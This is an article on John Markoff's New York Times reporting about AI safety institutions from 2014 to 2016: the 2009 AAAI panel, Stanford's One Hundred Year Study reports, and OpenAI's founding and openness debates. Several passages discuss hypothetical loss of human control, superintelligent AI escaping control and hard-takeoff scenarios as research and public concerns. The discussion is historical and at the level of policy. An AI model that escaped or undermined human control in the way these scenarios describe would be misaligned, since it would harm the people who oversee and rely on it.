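# John Markoff's Coverage of AI Safety Institutions, 2014 to 2016

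## Markoff and the debate about AI before December 2014

John Markoff is an American journalist who covered technology for The New York Times for 28 years, until he retired on 1 December 2016. In his last two years at the paper, he reported the creation of several organisations that set out to study or steer the effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones were the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a programme of periodic reports at Stanford University; OpenAI, a research laboratory; and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that five large technology companies founded. He had already been writing about some of the people involved for years, and he held firm views about intelligent machines.

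Markoff grew up in Palo Alto, next to Stanford, and began reporting on Silicon Valley in 1977. According to TechfestNW's *John Markoff* page, he joined the Times in March 1988 as its national computer writer, moved back west in 1992, worked for the Science section from 2010 through 2015 and returned to the business desk for 2016. He therefore covered the Stanford study and OpenAI as a science reporter, and the companies' partnership from the business desk. He also contributed to the series on Apple and other technology companies that won the Times staff a Pulitzer Prize in 2013. *Tech reporter Markoff retires from NY Times* (Roush, 2016) reports that he said at his farewell that he had been among the first to write about the digital world but had never become a native of it. He then joined the Computer History Museum as a historian, and later became an affiliate of Stanford's institute for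 human-centred AI.

Markoff's 2015 book, *Machines of Loving Grace*, contrasts two laboratories that started up on opposite sides of the Stanford campus in the early 1960s. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" a few years before, ran one of them and, by Markoff's account, meant to build machines that replaced people. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, ran the other. He wanted to design computers that extended human abilities, an aim he called intelligence augmentation, or IA. Markoff argues that engineers choose between the two aims each time they design people into a system or out of it. In 2023, on Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic*, he gave the example of a call centre, where a company can use the new software to make its operators smarter or to get rid of them. The distinction is not always clear, since Markoff describes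 the two designers of Siri, Apple's AI voice assistant, as disciples of Engelbart.

Markoff also used cars as an example when Todd Bishop, of the technology news site GeekWire, interviewed him on stage in Seattle in 2015. He said that when Google let its employees commute in its self-driving cars, some of them fell asleep, so the car could not hand back control in an emergency. Google responded with a car that had no steering wheel. Toyota was instead paying Stanford and MIT $50 million to develop a car that would leave the driver in charge and step in to correct mistakes. Markoff thought Toyota's approach was much more realistic. He said there was zero chance that Bishop's four-year-old daughter would be riding in a fully autonomous car when she reached driving age in twelve years. He was wrong, because Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a service with no human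 driver to the public in 2020.

### The 2009 panel

Markoff's reporting on the risks of AI dates back to at least July 2009. That early coverage involved Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who reappears in most of the later stories. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, Horvitz commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who later started Google's self-driving car project. The panel conferred by email and telephone for several months, then met privately in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

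The panel worked in three groups. One considered the pace of progress and the fear that people could lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. Another looked at shorter-term problems: privacy, criminal uses of AI, and how a machine and a person should pass control back and forth. The third dealt with ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage, and how it affects people when a machine displays feelings it does not have.

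The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control, a coming "singularity" (the moment when machines surpass people and change becomes too fast to follow), and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which then design better ones. The panel proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It also saw value in research on verifying how complex systems will behave, and some members wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that somebody could work out how likely one is.

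Markoff's story in the Times of 25 July 2009, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, would have given readers a different impression. It opened with a robot that recharges itself, computer viruses nobody can stop and Predator drones. In the next paragraph, Markoff described computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. A photograph of the robot was captioned with the question of whether today's servant would be tomorrow's master. Markoff did not report until the sixth paragraph that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of centralised superintelligences, though he had conceded just before that HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off.

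The alarm in Markoff's article had a basis in what scientists said. Horvitz told him that some research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory, which would be a kind of limit on research. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said the meeting had made him want to speak out, chiefly about the mass of personal data that companies were collecting. Much of the article dealt with crime, jobs and autonomous weapons, which the panel had also discussed. But the interim report, published a month later, contains no proposal to limit research.

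The two accounts also differ on the comparison with 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering after halting some of their own experiments. Markoff presented the AI meeting as a deliberate reference to the 1975 meeting and quoted Paul Berg, who had organised the earlier one, on the danger of waiting until public opposition hardens. Horvitz and Selman accepted the comparison only with regard to scientists' social responsibility. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their field's progress.

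Some computer scientists disliked the article. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compared it to bad science fiction. But the post is also evidence that the panel was less unanimous than its chairs' summary might suggest. Its author had talked to David McAllester, a panel member who expected machines to out-think people eventually, possibly within a couple of decades.

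### What had changed by late 2014

Five years later, the mood had shifted both inside and outside the field. In his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had felt no great urgency, and that the warnings of the time came from outsiders whom researchers thought alarmist. He now saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work. Software for recognising images and speech had improved quickly, largely through neural networks, programs that learn from examples. In a 2016 interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz attributed the progress to more data, more powerful computers and better algorithms.

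Well-known people were also warning about AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, arguing that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that harm them and be impossible to stop. The book became a Times best-seller, which The New Yorker's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) presented as somewhat surprising. In October Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI a year later, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race. Hawking's phrase is close to what researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. Science Friday's *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (2025) pointed out that definitions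 of AGI still vary.

Horvitz's views changed less than one might expect from Selman's slides. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the memo setting out his plan for the Stanford programme, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among many topics to study and asked how it could happen. He thought the fears needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted", but he also worried that public anxiety might slow or stop useful research. He expected delays in putting AI to use, in hospitals for example, to continue to do more harm than the dangers people talked about.

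### Thirty years of Times articles

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) tried to measure whether newspaper coverage of AI had become more fearful, using articles from the Times. Ethan Fast, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and Horvitz collected every article the Times had published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million, and extracted the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 of them. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents a time to read the paragraphs. Three workers rated each paragraph for relevance and, on a five-point scale, for optimism or pessimism about AI, and marked any specific hopes and fears it expressed.

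Coverage of AI, both optimistic and pessimistic, rose sharply from late 2009. Through the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control rose to more than three times its level in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also rose steeply. As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, where talk of losing control followed a similar trend.

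The tripling is based on little data, since the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years of coverage, fewer than three in every hundred paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one worker out of three had ticked it. When they tested that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, it caught every true case but was wrong about one time in five. Requiring two votes removed those errors but missed 41% of the true cases. The direction of the trend is believable, particularly given the Reddit result, but the exact multiple is less trustworthy.

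Horvitz was a subject of this coverage as well as one of the two people measuring it. The paper opens with a quotation from the December 2014 Times story about his Stanford study, and its example of rising fear about loss of control is a sentence from Markoff's 2009 story about Horvitz's panel. Fast and Horvitz mention that the 2009 story, which ran on the front page, came just before the surge in coverage, but they leave the cause of the surge open. The hopes and fears on the workers' checklist also drew on Horvitz's two studies. None of this makes the counts wrong, since paid strangers did the labelling, but the paper is partly recording the press attention that Horvitz's own projects attracted.

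### Markoff's own view of superintelligence

In pieces where he spoke for himself, Markoff was close to the opposite of a worrier, despite what the opening of the 2009 story might suggest. In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, an essay for the website Edge, Markoff (2015) found no evidence that machines were about to think as people do, though he expected them to imitate much of what people do soon.

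In May 2015, Markoff responded in the Times to warnings about AI from Musk, Hawking and, by then, Bill Gates. *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) cited as evidence a robotics contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to hold. The robots would have an hour for eight tasks that a person could finish in under ten minutes. None was autonomous, and they needed help to climb into the driver's seat of a vehicle. This only partly answers Hawking, because a robot's trouble with a ladder is weak evidence about what software could do without a body. The article's better argument came from Gill Pratt, who ran the contest. He said machines had made extraordinary progress in perception but very little in cognition, the planning and reasoning that real autonomy requires.

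Bishop asked Markoff that autumn how likely self-aware machines were by 2045. "Absolutely zero," Markoff answered. He cited the field's record of broken promises, such as the thinking machine that McCarthy had expected in 1963 to build within ten years. If he had to name an existential threat, he said, it would be genetic engineering. Still, he was glad that Musk and the others had raised the subject, because he thought people were handing decisions over to software, including decisions to kill, without thinking about the consequences, and that this more immediate issue was getting too little attention. On jobs, he had read the economists and concluded that nobody knew what would happen.

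He returned to the singularity in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol. In *When Is the Singularity?*, Markoff (2016) told readers that computers would not make them obsolete for a long time, "if ever". He wrote, without citing a survey, that a vast majority of AI researchers were sceptical. He also argued that the singularity depended on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that this doubling was close to stalling. The popular version of the singularity, with its curves of exponential growth, did depend on Moore's Law, but the older idea of an intelligence explosion depends on machines improving the design of machines, which does not require transistors to keep shrinking. Engineers can also get more computing power by using more chips.

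By May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Markoff had become much less certain. He told Emerson Collective that whether the new systems would augment people or replace them was "completely up in the air", and that he couldn't pretend to know how it would turn out. He recalled that in an early article, from December 1993, he had called the World Wide Web a map to buried treasure. By treasure he had meant information, but within two years commerce had overrun the web. He said that Silicon Valley's visionaries are always wrong, and that any forecast more than two or three years out might as well be science fiction. That rule counts equally against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would overtake people in 2045 and Markoff's own "absolutely zero" for the same year.

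## The Stanford One Hundred Year Study and its first report

Markoff's story about the Stanford programme, usually called AI100, ran in the Times in mid-December 2014 as "Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence". A City University of New York blog post, *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*, reproduces much of it. Markoff reported that Horvitz, who then ran Microsoft Research's Redmond campus, had approached John Hennessy, Stanford's president and a fellow computer scientist, with the idea of a long study of AI and its effects on society. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, agreed to pay for it.

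Sebastian Thrun told the Times, "My take is that A.I. is taking over," adding that a few humans might still be "in charge", but less and less so. He may have been predicting that machines would seize power, or he may have meant that people were letting software make more of their decisions, which was Markoff's own worry. Markoff's story listed more immediate dangers. Scientists feared that AI might put people out of work permanently, hand warfare over to robots and make surveillance easier.

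Horvitz told Markoff he was unconvinced by recent warnings that superintelligent machines were about to escape human control. But he said loss of control "scares people", so scientists should keep watching the technology and not dismiss the fears. His framing memo took much the same position, except that it left open whether such outcomes were possible. Markoff also wrote that the 2009 panel had found AI's advances largely positive. His 2009 story had described alarmed scientists and given little sign of that finding.

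Markoff wrote in his story that Horvitz had approached Hennessy "last year", meaning 2013, but Horvitz wrote in the memo that he made his proposal to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014 and that it was accepted that June. Both accounts could be right if Horvitz sounded out Hennessy first.

There was also confusion about who led the programme's committee. Jack Vaughan, a blogger who summarised Markoff's story, named Horvitz. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) made the same mistake and then corrected it. The chair was Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Horvitz, the donor, was one of the seven members. Vaughan suspected that Horvitz had reached his conclusions before the work began. After what he admitted was "cursory Googling", he thought that only Deirdre Mulligan, a lawyer at Berkeley, looked ready to accept that AI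 might have downsides. That was unfair to at least one other member, Tom Mitchell, who had worried about personal data after the 2009 meeting.

### Horvitz's plan

In the memo, Horvitz explained that the 2009 panel had raised too many questions to settle at once. A hundred-year programme could return to them and build up an archive, and he thought a university would be its most stable home. A Standing Committee with rotating members oversees the work. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel, which spends about a year assessing AI's progress and its effects on people, then publishes a report with recommendations. The committee can also order special studies between reports.

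Horvitz suggested 18 topics, which fall into five rough groups:

- Progress and its benefits: technical trends and surprises, the main opportunities for AI, and delays in putting working systems to use.
- Effects on society: privacy, democracy and freedom, law, ethics, and economics.
- Hostile uses: warfare and crime.
- Control: collaboration between people and machines, the safety of autonomous systems, and loss of control.
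- Minds and public understanding: human cognition, the psychology of living with smart machines, communication with the public, neuroscience, and the philosophy of mind.

Some of Horvitz's questions are still relevant. Under democracy, he asked what would happen if somebody trained a system to change how people vote without their noticing. Under crime, he imagined malicious software that experiments on its victims to improve its skills. Under ethics, he asked whether a system that sounds human on the telephone should have to say it is a machine, and he told The Stanford Daily he wondered when the law would require it.

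He described two ways people had speculated that humans could lose control of AI, through a slow and insidious refinement of AI systems or through a fast "singularity". He proposed research into whether either was possible and what would make it less likely. He expected this research to calm people, either by showing that the outcomes they feared were infeasible or by pointing to precautions. He did not propose any limit on AI research.

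Horvitz's more practical ideas concerned the safety of autonomous systems. Researchers could use mathematical proof and program verification to establish that a system will stay within safe bounds. They could also build systems that detect when they lack the knowledge to act and then ask a person for help. He noted that progress here would also be relevant to loss of control. He also suggested that psychologists could study where the fear of superintelligence comes from and how much popular stories contribute to it.

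### Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030

The committee had expected several years to prepare the first report. But AI was soon attracting so much public attention that the committee shortened the schedule, as Grosz and Stone (2018) recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*. The committee chose Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to chair a panel of 17, which started work in autumn 2015. The members drafted their sections in a single day at a conference the following February, revised them over the next months and published the report on 1 September 2016.

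Because of the haste, the panel was less varied in geography and discipline than Grosz and Stone would have liked, as they conceded. Fourteen of the 17 members worked in the United States, including Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) is about a typical North American city. The panel chose eight domains: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. For each, it reviewed the previous fifteen years and looked ahead to the next fifteen. It expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon, but thought household robots would be limited to narrow jobs, like vacuuming, because reliable machinery is expensive. It warned that software for predicting crime could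 lead the police to target innocent people, though it hoped careful use might reduce human bias. The panel worked from the premise that no "general purpose" AI existed, and that each system did one kind of task and took years of specialised work to build.

The panel expected AI to replace tasks before it replaced whole occupations. As one example, it cited a 2011 article by Markoff about software that had taken over parts of a first-year lawyer's work. But in the longer term, the panel wrote, most citizens' labour might be worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living, and without new policies a small group at the top might collect most of the gains. It raised the possibility of a guaranteed basic income and thought it was not too soon to start debating how to share the wealth.

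Markoff wrote about the report on the day it came out, in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the article concerns talks among five technology companies, but several paragraphs cover the Stanford report. He named employment as one of the panel's subjects but did not mention its forecast about the value of labour.

Markoff did tell readers that the panel had not looked at warfare. The panel attributed this to the decision to study North American cities, and added that it did not mean to play down the importance of military AI. But the Standing Committee had chosen that setting, and a different one would have kept the subject in. War was one of Horvitz's original 18 topics, and he had pointed out in the memo that weapons had used AI methods for decades.

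Markoff also wrote that the report did not consider the possibility of a singularity. Stone told him the omission was "a conscious decision not to give credence to this". But the panel did briefly take a position. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and wrote in its overview that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Its reason was that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. This supports the claim that AI is not an imminent threat, but not the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible, because what engineers will build in the next few years is little evidence of what is possible.

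Leaving out the singularity was defensible in a report that stopped at 2030. Grosz and Stone explained that the panel wanted a sober assessment, so it deliberately gave little weight to views it thought too optimistic or too pessimistic. But the panel did not do the study of people's fears that Horvitz had asked for, and someone already worried about superintelligence would have found little in the report to change their mind.

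### What the panel said about regulation

One sentence in Markoff's article misstates the panel's position on regulation. He wrote that the panel argues that "it will be impossible to regulate A.I." In the next sentence he quoted the panel's consensus that "attempts to regulate A.I. in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ greatly between domains.

Markoff turned the panel's claim about what governments should do into one about what they can do, and he dropped the words "in general". The panel objected to rules for AI as a whole, and its point about domains is, if anything, an argument for separate rules for cars, hospitals and police forces. Its point about definitions partly excuses Markoff, because it is hard to write a law about something nobody can define. But an attentive reader could still have worked out the panel's view from the article,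 because two paragraphs earlier Markoff had quoted Stone as saying "We're not saying that there should be no regulation", only that there was a right way and a wrong way to do it.

The panel wanted government officials at every level to have enough technical expertise to assess AI systems themselves. According to Grosz and Stone's summary of the policy section, it also wanted AI systems to be open to inspection, or at least to reverse engineering (taking a system apart to work out how it operates). Academics, government experts and journalists with no stake in a product could then check its fairness, security, privacy and social effects. The panel also wanted companies to draw up best practices and follow them.

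The panel was nevertheless wary of regulation. "Poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake", it wrote, and it wanted governments to remove "overbearing" obstacles in healthcare. Markoff was right to convey the panel's scepticism, but he overstated it.

Markoff also made a smaller mistake, reporting that the panel called for more public and private spending on AI. The panel specifically wanted more spending on interdisciplinary research into AI's effects on society, which it thought was badly underfunded. Together, the two mistakes make the panel sound friendlier to the technology companies than it was, and they appeared in an article about companies that hoped to police themselves before regulators stepped in. To his credit, Markoff told readers that Horvitz funded the Stanford project and also took part in the companies' talks.

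The copy of the article on a Stanford neuroscience website has no correction. Two years later, Grosz and Stone cited coverage by the Times and other outlets as a sign of their report's success, and they did not complain about the coverage.

### The reports of 2021 and 2026

After the first report, AI100 started the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI research, performance and effects. The index is now an independent project at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which also houses AI100. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the index's ninth edition.

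AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in 2021. According to Stanford HAI, the Standing Committee wrote 14 questions for a new panel of 17 to answer. The committee intended later panels to answer the same questions so that readers could compare the reports. Michael Littman of Brown University, who chaired the panel, said that in five years AI had moved out of the laboratory and into people's lives.

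The tone had also changed. GeekWire recalled that the 2016 panel had played down a Terminator-style uprising and warned that fear and suspicion would get in the way of work on safety. The new panel wrote about abuses already under way, such as faked videos, bots that manipulate public opinion, biased algorithms and systems that piece together private information from several sources. These are all near-term effects, so the new tone did not reflect a change of mind about superintelligence. The new panel also judged AI's economic significance "comparatively small" so far. Oren Etzioni, who had served on the 2016 panel, thought this might be an understatement, since AI is often one component of a product made by Apple or Amazon.

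The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on schedule on 10 November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired a panel of 12. The authors were more international than in 2016. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) names three who work in Germany. The list of standing questions shrank from 14 to 12.

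*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) sets out the panel's main conclusions, about half of which concern risk. The panel considers cybersecurity a major danger, both because people abuse AI and because powerful systems might themselves cause harm. It thinks faked images and recordings have ended the assumption that photographic and audio evidence is inherently trustworthy. Military AI, which the first panel left out, is now "a transformative force in active conflicts".

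The panel also wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", though that conclusion does not specify which risks. In 2018, Grosz and Stone had applied the phrase "science fiction" to general-purpose AI. Eight years later, Wooldridge called powerful general-purpose tools "an everyday reality" in a statement that Constantin quoted. Such tools also weaken the 2016 panel's case against general regulation, which was more persuasive when each system did one job in one domain. A single model can now give medical advice and find security flaws in code, and rules written for hospitals would cover only the medical advice.

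The new panel's view of the economy was close to the 2021 panel's. It could not find AI's impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, despite record investment, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". It was much more modest about forecasting than the panel that had tried to describe life in 2030. "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," it warned. Smith reports that the panel found AI governance fragmented, with little agreement among states about where it should go, and that the public has had little say in how companies develop and use the technology.

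## The founding of OpenAI, December 2015

On 11 December 2015, a year after the Stanford story, the Times published Markoff's "Artificial-Intelligence Research Center Is Founded by Silicon Valley Investors", about the founding of OpenAI. The Lifeboat Foundation (2015), a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, posted several passages from the story on its blog that day. OpenAI's backers included Elon Musk, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Markoff reported that OpenAI would be a nonprofit in San Francisco and that its long-range goal, according to Musk, was to create AGI. Musk also stressed that OpenAI would work on technologies that augment people rather than replace them, the distinction at the centre of Markoff's book.

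Markoff wrote that the backers planned to commit $1 billion in the long term but would spend only a small fraction of it in the first few years. Musk said that every listed contributor had made a substantial commitment, and that people should view OpenAI as "at least a billion-dollar project".

Markoff called the backers "investors", as the headline did. The word fit poorly because people who give money to a nonprofit get no shares or return. OpenAI described them as "donating" in its announcement. Ten years later, one of the donors, Elon Musk, took OpenAI to trial over its use of his money.

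### The announcement and the other reports

Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, signed the announcement with "the OpenAI team". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted it the same day on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, were OpenAI's co-chairs.

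The announcement is vaguer than Markoff's story about what OpenAI meant to build. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that human-level AI might come within reach at some unpredictable time, and that it would then be important to have a leading research institution willing to put everyone's interests before its own. They did not write that OpenAI would try to create human-level AI itself. Musk did tell the Times that, and he and Altman had already agreed on it. In June, Altman had emailed him that the mission would be "to create the first general AI", and Musk had replied "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes their exchange. Because the emails in this compilation came out through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's responses to it, it may well be missing material that suited neither side.

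The announcement doesn't include the remark about augmenting people either. Its closest statement is Brockman and Sutskever's belief that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". Given Markoff's interests, he might have steered Musk towards the subject, but Reuters' *Elon Musk and Other Tech Leaders Pour $1 Billion Into Artificial Intelligence* opened with the same idea, so either Musk was saying it to several reporters or Reuters had read the Times.

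The phrase about human wills was an odd way to describe a laboratory that hoped to build AGI, which could replace people whatever its makers intended. In the founders' emails, the phrase is mostly about power. They wanted AI in many hands so that no one company, and Google in particular, would control it. Altman argued in his first email to Musk on the subject, in May 2015, that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first.

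Other outlets chose a different emphasis. Higginbotham (2015) reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that several technology giants had joined to invest $1 billion, but six of the nine named donors were individuals. Higginbotham also called the money "donated", when the donors had only committed it. But Higginbotham reasonably asked why OpenAI had involved nobody from Washington and no activists who believed that algorithms had already treated their communities unfairly.

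MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* began with the dangers of superintelligent AI and said there had been "little practical effort" to deal with them, though that was starting to change. *OpenAI and other news* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported that Cambridge and three other universities had launched a centre on the future of intelligence on 3 December. The centre had a grant of $15 million over ten years, a small fraction of the billion dollars in the MIT Technology Review title.

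The Times headline mentioned neither Musk nor the billion dollars, while the other three each mentioned at least one. Editors usually write headlines, so this may not have been Markoff's decision. His story still compares well with the others because it stated the goal of AGI in plain words and included the caveat about spending, which Reuters and Fortune also printed but MIT Technology Review did not.

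### Drafting for recruits and reporters

On 22 November, Brockman told Musk that the announcement should appeal to the research community, or at least to the part of it they wanted to hire. Musk wanted it aimed more at the general public, with a link at the end to a longer version for recruits, because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed".

By 8 December he was emphasizing recruitment more. He wrote to Altman that the opening summary would be "what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes", and that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Reuters, Fortune and MIT Technology Review did all quote the opening lines about benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

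Musk and Altman each drafted an opening for the announcement that day, and both acknowledged that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. The published version describes the work as "difficult" and doesn't mention pay. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and he asked Musk whether he could raise salaries. Sutskever, whom the announcement named as research director, didn't give his final decision until that day. According to an email Brockman sent in February 2016, OpenAI raised the founding team's pay from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

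### The billion dollars

Brockman and Altman originally planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November, Musk replied to Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. He added, "This is real," and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

The $1 billion figure began as a way to make OpenAI look credible, but Musk had promised to cover any shortfall. What he told the Times about everyone's substantial commitments was therefore incomplete at best, because less than three weeks earlier the total had depended on that promise.

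After Musk began legal action against it, OpenAI wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk testified in April 2026 that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Three years earlier, he had claimed on X that he had donated $100 million.

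If Musk's own figure is used, the nonprofit raised about $130 million. That is 13% of the billion, with less than 4% of the billion coming from Musk. To keep his promise to make up the difference, he would have had to give roughly $900 million more. Brockman and Altman's original target was a little below what OpenAI raised. Reuters had asked Norman Winarsky, a co-founder of Siri, what a billion dollars could do. He predicted a "tremendous impact" and mentioned that the government programme behind Siri had invested $150 million over five years. OpenAI raised slightly less than that as a nonprofit.

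Markoff's caveat was accurate. Even if OpenAI had spent every dollar it raised, that would have been 13% of the billion, a small fraction (OpenAI's own word was "tiny"). But the caveat was about how fast OpenAI would spend the money, so a reader would have assumed that the rest was coming.

OpenAI and Musk disagree about why the money never came. OpenAI says that Musk withheld his funding in late 2017, during negotiations over who would control a new company, and that Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. Musk testified that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. He conceded in court that he had said he would commit up to a billion dollars, according to techyes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). Bloomberg Government wrote that OpenAI had announced a commitment of up to $1 billion by Musk, but in the announcement the billion is the total for all nine donors.

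### How open OpenAI should be

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?", an early objection to OpenAI's plan. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the archive sent Musk a link to it. The correspondent warned that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered the same morning.

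Sutskever summarised the argument that by publishing everything, OpenAI would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. The argument applies if AI at some point improves very suddenly, in what researchers call a hard takeoff, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. In a hard takeoff, other people would have little time to respond.

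He did not dispute any of this. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would make sense to "start being less open". The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". For now, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI attached the email to its 2024 post, but the quotation in the post's text stopped just before the part about recruitment.

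The founders had expected from the start to keep some things back, although this looks like a retreat under criticism. In June 2015 Altman wrote of an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. There was also a trace of this in the announcement. Musk's and Altman's drafts of 8 December were about spreading AI "as broadly as possible", but in the text that Conn copied three days later, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

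Few readers would have noticed the last word, "safely". The announcement also promised that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, and Higginbotham took this to mean that it would make all its advances public. By June 2026, the copy of the announcement on OpenAI's website, credited to OpenAI (2015), omitted "safely" and read "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It is hard to see why OpenAI would remove the word, because it supports the company's later argument that its mission never implied open-sourcing AGI.

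When a fact-checker at Wired asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, OpenAI was willing to admit limits to its openness. Brockman drafted an answer and Musk approved it. Without mentioning recruitment, Brockman wrote that giving the research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

Brockman's reply to a second question from Wired contains the founders' best case for openness. He wrote that if there are many AI agents with about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. That depends on the agents staying roughly equal, but in a hard takeoff one of them pulls far ahead. Who is right therefore depends largely on how suddenly AI improves, and neither Brockman nor Sutskever offered an estimate. Sutskever's other views at the time strengthened the objection. In February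 2016 he told Musk that the field could not yet build AI because it lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. That would make ideas the most valuable thing OpenAI could give away by publishing.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

By July 2017, Sutskever had changed his mind about hardware. He now thought neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed modern computers, and he wanted to increase OpenAI's graphics chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. His email appears in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a timeline OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars, far more than they thought they could raise as a nonprofit.

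Musk had doubted the nonprofit form before the launch, telling Altman on 20 November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company, but they then argued over who would run it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. That September he registered a company for the purpose. Musk told the jury in 2026 that his majority would have shrunk quickly as new investors joined, and that the others had gone back on their agreement. After this dispute, he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and left in February 2018.

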